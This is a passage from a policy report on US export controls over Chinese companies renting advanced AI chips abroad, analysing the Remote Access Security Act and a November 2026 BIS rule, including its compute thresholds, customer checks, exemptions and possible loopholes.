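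Some of the imported chips may also have been sent on to other countries. Singapore and Malaysia have been investigating whether companies sent servers routed through Malaysia to undeclared destinations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Smuggling can be hard to distinguish from renting because a rental business has a legitimate reason to import many chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and US authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

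Electricity capacity gives a rough upper limit on the number of AI chips in Malaysia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. If 20,000 H100s use 25 megawatts, three gigawatts would power 2.4 million of them, not counting the power needed for cooling. The real number must be much lower, because many data centres run ordinary servers and some of that capacity was still under construction. Patel thought much of the growth was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, but gave no breakdown.

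The most specific estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which projects that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (reported in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Nobody has measured this share, so the projected growth is more believable than the exact figures.

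Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This may improve import data, but it would not show who was using the chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress tried to close the gap by treating remote use like an export. The House of Representatives passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. The full House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record.

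The bill would add "remote access" to the law that authorises export controls. Its text (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) defines this as a foreign person's use, over a network, of a controlled item located elsewhere. The definition applies only if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill contains no compute threshold and no list of customers whom providers must refuse, so BIS would have to decide both.

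Representative Michael Baumgartner, a supporter of the bill, told the House that it covered people from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the definition uses the term "a foreign person", which could include a customer in Germany. Tan reports that industry groups and foreign governments object to it, and this breadth helps explain why.

The bill matters most for data centres inside the United States. Tan argues that BIS could already restrict rentals abroad by attaching conditions to export licences for chips, though it had not used that power by May 2026. BIS has much less control over an American provider that buys chips at home and rents them to a Chinese company, because no export takes place. If only rentals abroad became illegal, Chinese companies could move their business to American data centres, where some already rent. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Patel called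 ByteDance a top customer of Oracle and Google.

The Senate had not acted on the bill by mid-2026. Senator David McCormick introduced a companion version in December 2025, and wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as referred to the Banking Committee. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* shows the House bill still in the same committee in June 2026. The Korea Times reports that in November 2026 senators were considering other proposals, including chip tracking and closer alignment with allies' restrictions.

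A weaker House bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). It might catch a customer who lied to a provider. In the INF Tech deal, however, the seller had found the Chinese customer before Indosat bought the servers, so neither the seller nor Indosat had much reason to report the deal. The newsletter Chip Briefing supports compulsory identity checks with reports to the government. These measures would have revealed the rental, but the government would still have needed a rule to stop it.

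### Whether to cut off the rentals

The main argument for allowing rentals is that the chips stay outside China and a provider can disconnect the customer. Tan describes cloud controls as leverage that the US government could use quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but only once. Using it early would give up that leverage and push China to build its own chips faster.

Disconnecting a customer stops future training but doesn't recover a model that the customer has already trained. ByteDance could copy the weights to Beijing after a two-week run and keep using them on any chips it had there. The US government also can't directly disconnect a customer of Aolani or Indosat. It would have to press the provider, perhaps by threatening its future chip supply. Tan says many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years. The argument is therefore stronger for American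 providers, which are directly subject to US law.

American agencies can legally collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so Chinese training runs on American clouds could reveal what Chinese developers can do. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries for this reason. If so, allowing rentals in Malaysia gives American agencies less intelligence than allowing them in Virginia.

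Supporters of controls say it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow the equivalent rental. Representative Bill Huizenga said in the House debate, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." A rented chip does have fewer uses, since it can't go into an autonomous weapon or work reliably on a battlefield without a network connection. But Tan notes that remote access is enough to train frontier models and analyse intelligence. If the ban is meant to slow the development of China's most capable models, rentals still give Chinese firms much of the computing power it was supposed to deny them.

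Each side also claims that its policy would give Washington more bargaining power. Nvidia says access to American compute keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Supporters of controls argue that Beijing has less reason to bargain over chip sales while its companies can rent better chips elsewhere. Tan describes a lukewarm Chinese response to the offer of H200s. This is consistent with the argument for controls, but Beijing was also pressing its companies to use Chinese chips.

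Controls could provoke retaliation. When the United States extended its export restrictions to Chinese companies' majority-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, partly in response to US tariffs. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American weapons makers depend.

Providers in Southeast Asia could also switch to Chinese chips to avoid American customer checks. They probably won't do so soon, because Chinese chipmakers have few AI chips to spare for export. Washington therefore has more room to impose controls now than it may have once Chinese production catches up.

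## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which requires a US licence for many of the rentals that Chinese companies had been arranging abroad. It took effect on 19 November, when it appeared in the Federal Register. Because it is an interim final rule, it applies during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise it afterwards.

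National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists three ways in which a Chinese company could get the computing power of chips it could not legally buy. It could rent them in a foreign data centre, have a middleman divert them through a third country, or design its own chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. The rule addresses all three. It addresses the third by requiring chip factories, and the companies that package and test chips, to get a licence for certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this requirement will immediately disrupt Israeli designers that don't already have approval, because companies based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised.

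### The threshold in chips and in FLOP

The control on renting covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them and related software. A supplier needs a licence to send them to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the site supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to what this report calls "restricted companies". These have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

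Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips in a group. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so it takes 759 H100s to exceed 12 million. The table gives the equivalent number for other chips, using National Law Review's figures.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
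| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

National Law Review counts 758 H100s because it uses a slightly higher TPP for the chip. Nvidia also sells B200s in racks of 72. Four racks come to about 10.4 million TPP, so a data centre crosses the threshold with the fifth. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta had 32 racks, nearly seven times the threshold, and the 36,000 B200s that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would be 108 times the threshold.

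Dividing the threshold of 12 million by 16, the number of bits in each number, gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5×10^17 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, chips with that speed perform about 9.5×10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They would need more than four years to train the 4×10^25 FLOP model in the earlier example, or about half that with 8-bit numbers. A restricted company can therefore still train a fairly large model without anyone applying for a licence, but not one near the frontier.

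This threshold is low compared with those in earlier American rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 759 H100s draw about one megawatt, excluding cooling.

The threshold limits how many chips restricted companies can use, and the wording quoted by National Law Review sets no minimum rental period. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for a year stays below the threshold and can perform about 9.4×10^24 FLOP. If it rents 10,000 for one day, it uses thirteen times the threshold but performs only about 3.4×10^23 FLOP. BIS has a practical reason to limit chips rather than computation, since a supplier can find out before shipping how many chips a customer has reserved, but not how heavily the customer will use them.

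A rental that exceeds the threshold can still be legal, because BIS will review applications case by case. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a stricter standard for sales, with a presumption of denial for most sales of these chips to Chinese companies. BIS could therefore let a customer rent chips that it wouldn't let them buy.

### Who counts as the customer

A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by leasing through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS also expects data centres to check whether customers are under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by anyone in the listed places, so that companies can't escape the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", such as turning the subsidiary into a separate company.

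Lawyers disagree about how far this extends the rule. Suppose a Chinese group spins off an AI laboratory headquartered in Singapore, keeps 40% of the shares and retains the right to appoint most of the directors. The laboratory may have no parent company in the usual sense. Holland & Knight thinks BIS appears to be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes any company owned or controlled by people in China as covered. But most of the law firms describe a licence requirement that mentions only headquarters and ultimate parents. Given this disagreement, a cautious data-centre operator would treat the laboratory as restricted.

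The rule also covers contract shuffling in which an independent company signs the lease, because it applies to access provided "for" a restricted company as well as access provided to it. For example, BIS's introduction to the rule describes a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or supplies it with models.

The last of these covers much more than sham leases. A French developer that rents 5,000 H100s in Norway to train its own model, and later licenses that model to a carmaker in Shenzhen, is supplying a model to a restricted company. The Norwegian data centre's chip supplier may need permission from BIS if it has reason to know about that licence when it ships the chips. It is unclear from BIS's example how much of the developer's compute would count, or whether publishing a model's weights for anyone to download counts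 as supplying it. If the developer uses 500 of the chips on work for the carmaker, those chips come to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but all 5,000 come to 79 million.

### Adding up rentals at several data centres

BIS counts "linked data centers" together because a provider might divide a large rental between two buildings. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and the link can be purely digital. If a provider rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s in one city and 500 in another, and runs them as a single cluster, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the rental needs a licence.

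WilmerHale says that BIS counts the access restricted companies receive at one data centre or across linked ones, and the wording quoted by National Law Review is also based on what the data centre provides. The law firms don't describe BIS adding up a customer's access across unrelated providers, so the customer's worldwide total has no limit of its own. The table shows four arrangements.

| Rentals by restricted companies | Aggregate TPP (million) | Licence needed under the 12-million test? |
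|---|---|---|
| One company rents 1,000 H100s in one data centre | 15.8 | Yes |
| One company rents 500 in each of two linked data centres | 15.8 together | Yes |
| One company rents 700 from each of ten unrelated providers | 11.1 at each, 110.8 in all | No, unless the sites are linked |
| Five companies rent 200 each in one data centre | 3.2 each, 15.8 together | Yes, if BIS adds the customers together |

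The company with ten providers has 7,000 H100s, more than nine times the threshold. If it could use them together efficiently, it would finish the 4×10^25 FLOP run in about five and a half months. Connecting the sites to train one model might make them linked data centres, since they would share a workload. But each provider sees only its own 700 chips and may not know about the other nine rentals. If it doesn't, neither it nor its supplier has the knowledge that triggers the rule. If the company uses the sites separately, for inference or small experiments, they are not linked.

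BIS would also have difficulty noticing the pattern. The new control doesn't require providers to report rentals below the threshold, so BIS has no reports of them to add up. Counting by customer would need a lower reporting threshold for providers, like the one Egan and Heim propose.

The summaries leave unclear whether BIS would count several customers in one data centre together or separately. WilmerHale refers to access for "companies", while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to access for "a company". If BIS adds customers together, five Chinese start-ups with 200 H100s each would put the data centre over the threshold. If it tests each customer separately, a hundred unrelated Chinese companies could rent 750 H100s each, or 75,000 in total, without the data centre needing a licence under this test.

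Counting tenants together fits BIS's stated aim of keeping large volumes of compute away from restricted companies, and the plural wording supports it. But a start-up that wants ten chips might then find that earlier tenants have used up the limit, as an early buyer could have used up a country's allocation under the Diffusion Rule.

### The older test of more than half

BIS says that a second restriction has applied to rentals since 2023. That year's rule required a licence for advanced chips sent abroad "for" a restricted company. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS explains that this includes chips the company bought "directly or indirectly" and chips in a data centre where it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the computing capacity, with "primary" meaning more than 50%.

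A percentage test gives different results from a fixed threshold, as the table shows for a single Chinese customer.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented by the Chinese company | Share | Over 50%? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 1,400 | 750 | 54% | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 750 | 38% | No | No |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | No | Yes |

The older test therefore restricts even tiny data centres that exist mainly for one Chinese customer, and the newer one restricts large rentals in big data centres. Together they would cover most of the known deals. Neither restricts a company that rents up to 758 H100s and no more than half of the site.

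The provider in the table's second row can lower the customer's share without reducing the number of chips the customer uses. If it installs another 200 H100s for another customer, the Chinese company has 750 out of 1,600, or 47%. The provider could also try to define the data centre as the whole campus instead of one hall. Two Chinese companies with 30% each would apparently pass too, because BIS's explanation refers to "an entity" as the primary user.

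A company's share of a data centre's compute also depends on whether idle chips count. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, of which a Chinese company rents 400, other customers rent 200, and 400 are idle. The Chinese company has 40% of the installed capacity but does two thirds of the computing. BIS refers both to "total compute" and to the data centre's "computing capacity", and the second phrase suggests that idle chips count towards the total.

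These definitions affect whether the sale of the racks that INF Tech rented needed a licence. If the 32 racks held all the advanced chips at the Jakarta site, INF Tech was the exclusive user and the sale needed a licence on BIS's reading. If the racks were part of a much larger cluster, INF Tech's share could have been below half. BIS might then argue that INF Tech was the indirect purchaser, since Indosat reportedly bought the racks only once it had a customer for them.

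### What suppliers have to find out

Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows, and in export law knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. That alone would make suppliers better off not asking who rents the chips, so BIS expects them to obtain the data centre's KYC records, including its checks on ownership and control, and to be able to produce them. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

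This has the opposite effect to California's default value, which rewards importers of coal power for not disclosing its source. A data centre that doesn't disclose its customers risks getting no chips, so those with nothing to hide have a strong reason to answer. The presumption also penalises data centres that can't answer, perhaps because a privacy law forbids them to share customer records or because they sell through resellers that won't name their own clients. It does little against a data centre that gives a false answer supported by plausible documents.

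National Law Review describes the duty as diligence "two layers deep", because a chip seller has to know its customer's customers. The rule also covers intermediaries, which adds a third layer. In the French developer's case, Nvidia's distributor would have to ask the Norwegian data centre about the French tenant, and then about the tenant's client in Shenzhen. Because the French company pays the bills, the data centre would probably learn about the Chinese client only by asking.

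The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a Japanese provider imports 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese companies and needs no licence. Six months later, a Chinese developer offers to rent 1,000 of them. Although the chips would stay in place, BIS treats the change to a restricted use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the provider must get a licence before accepting the customer. WilmerHale notes that this requirement applies to whoever has the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and that data centres run abroad by American companies are not exempt.

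A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that later restricted use will need one, so the provider can't easily claim it didn't know. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) concludes that a data centre has to keep checking whether an acceptable use has changed since installation. One such change would be a Chinese company buying a tenant halfway through a five-year lease.

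Building the servers abroad does not avoid the rule either. US export rules normally exempt foreign products if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. BIS removed that exemption for anyone who knows that the product will go to a restricted use, so the rule treats a server assembled in Taiwan like one assembled in California. BIS can also notify individual companies in writing that they need a licence for particular items or destinations, which would let it act against a newly discovered scheme without amending the rule.

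### Licences for five countries

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever will use them. BIS considers chips in these countries at higher risk of being diverted to forbidden buyers. It will judge applications case by case, based partly on the strength of the country's export controls and how well its officials work with BIS on enforcement. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list.

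The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must then send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

A supplier needs a licence to sell Aolani Cloud 1,000 B200s for Malaysian hospitals, but would only have to report the sale if Microsoft imported the same chips for the same hospitals. The requirement depends on the recipient's nationality, so being American does not help a server maker such as Aivres when it sells to Indosat. If Aivres kept the racks and rented them out in Jakarta, it would avoid the five-country requirement but still be subject to the 12-million test.

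This favours American cloud companies over local ones, as the Diffusion Rule did in Poland. It also gives BIS much better information about where chips go. None of the law firms mentions a minimum quantity, so a Brazilian university would apparently need a licence for one server.

Japan is not on the list, although Tencent rents 15,000 B200s there. For Japan, as for most of the world, BIS relies on suppliers and data centres to identify restricted customers. The United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for deals that involve only companies BIS has approved in advance. A&O Shearman reports that licence applications for other deals carry a presumption of approval.

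### Recommendation systems

The 12-million test doesn't apply to a "commercial recommender system", for which a restricted company may rent any amount of compute. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. According to WilmerHale, the rule defines such a system as one the company built solely to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and uses for nothing else. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify.

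ByteDance is an obvious candidate for the exemption, since TikTok depends on choosing which video to show next. It could rent 10,000 H100s in Norway to train and run the system that ranks videos, but would lose the exemption if it used the same machines at night to train a chatbot. A shopping site would also not qualify if its recommender wrote a short description of each product.

Because of the exemption, whether the rule applies depends on what the chips are used for. Shipping records don't show this, and a customer could try to hide it from the data centre. A report filed before the chips arrive shows only what the customer intended. Two weeks of undeclared training on a cluster of 10,000 H100s would amount to about 5×10^24 FLOP.

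### Rentals that already existed

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one face restrictions on future exports to them. The rule doesn't define a significant volume, though WilmerHale and A&O Shearman think the 12-million threshold is a reasonable guide. Shipments already on their way could proceed under the earlier rules if they arrived within 30 days.

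According to these firms, a data centre must hold the licence by the deadline, so applying on the last day may not be enough. A provider that fails to get a licence would have to either break a contract that may have years to run or risk its supply of new chips. For a provider with no plans to expand, losing future supply may be cheaper, at least until its chips are out of date.

### What the repeal removed

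The new rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, decided on 12 May 2026 that the press release was itself a "rule". The press release therefore could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress, so the Diffusion Rule remained on the books, unenforced, for a year and a half.

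The repeal removes the three groups of countries, the fixed allowances and the special status for data-centre companies, including the requirement that American cloud companies keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Poland can now import any number of H100s, and an American company may put most of its chips abroad. BIS still limits which companies can use chips located abroad, but it no longer caps the number of chips in each country.

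The controls on model weights are also gone. A Brazilian developer that trains a model in Virginia can now export the weights to Brazil without the licence that the Diffusion Rule would have required. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips can likewise take the weights to China without a licence, provided the training complied with the new rule.

BIS kept its claim of jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips in question, and if BIS had dropped that claim, a Taiwanese server maker could supply a data centre in Malaysia without US permission.

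### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS told cloud companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power was not an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the companies built their compliance procedures on that understanding. The Act would have given BIS explicit power over remote access. BIS supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the change in law, and Congress described the bill as expanding the agency's authority. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS issued the rule.

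WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. It also sees signs of disagreement inside the government, because BIS's announcement describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

BIS responds in the rule that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA.

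That argument is fairly good for new shipments. BIS is still licensing the export of a physical chip and only asking what the buyer will do with it, as it does under other controls. The argument is weaker for the Japanese provider that takes on a Chinese customer, because the chips don't move, although export law already defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. It is weakest for a rental that began before the rule, because neither the chips' location nor their use has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift.

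National Law Review points out that the rule also leaves out data centres in the United States because it relies on exports. A Chinese developer that loses its chips in Malaysia could therefore still rent replacements in Virginia. Washington would probably need the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law to stop that.

### The claim about 2023

BIS says the 2023 restriction "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments in which a restricted company receives or uses the chips itself. Its claim covers restricted companies that bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or that took more than half of a data centre's compute. National Law Review presents the claim more broadly, as making all such rentals illegal since 2023. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement, as it now explains it, to report themselves.

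Even the narrower claim surprised lawyers. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says flatly that earlier controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access. The 50% figure is especially problematic, because a supplier in 2024 could hardly have applied a test that BIS explained in 2026. BIS has a stronger case where a Chinese customer arranged the purchase and a local company only held the chips.

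The claim also complicates the 90-day transition. Suppose a Malaysian data centre bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rents 1,200 of them to a Chinese company. The data centre needs a licence to continue the rental, but its application would reveal that the customer has 60% of the compute, which, on BIS's reading, suggests the original sale was illegal. If it doesn't apply, it may lose access to new chips.

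### Enforcement abroad

BIS can't inspect a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's cooperation. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. The week before the rule, Malaysia announced a plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Officials could compare these disclosures with American licences and monthly reports, and discrepancies could expose smuggled chips. They would still need a data centre's customer records to find a Chinese tenant behind a local company's lease.
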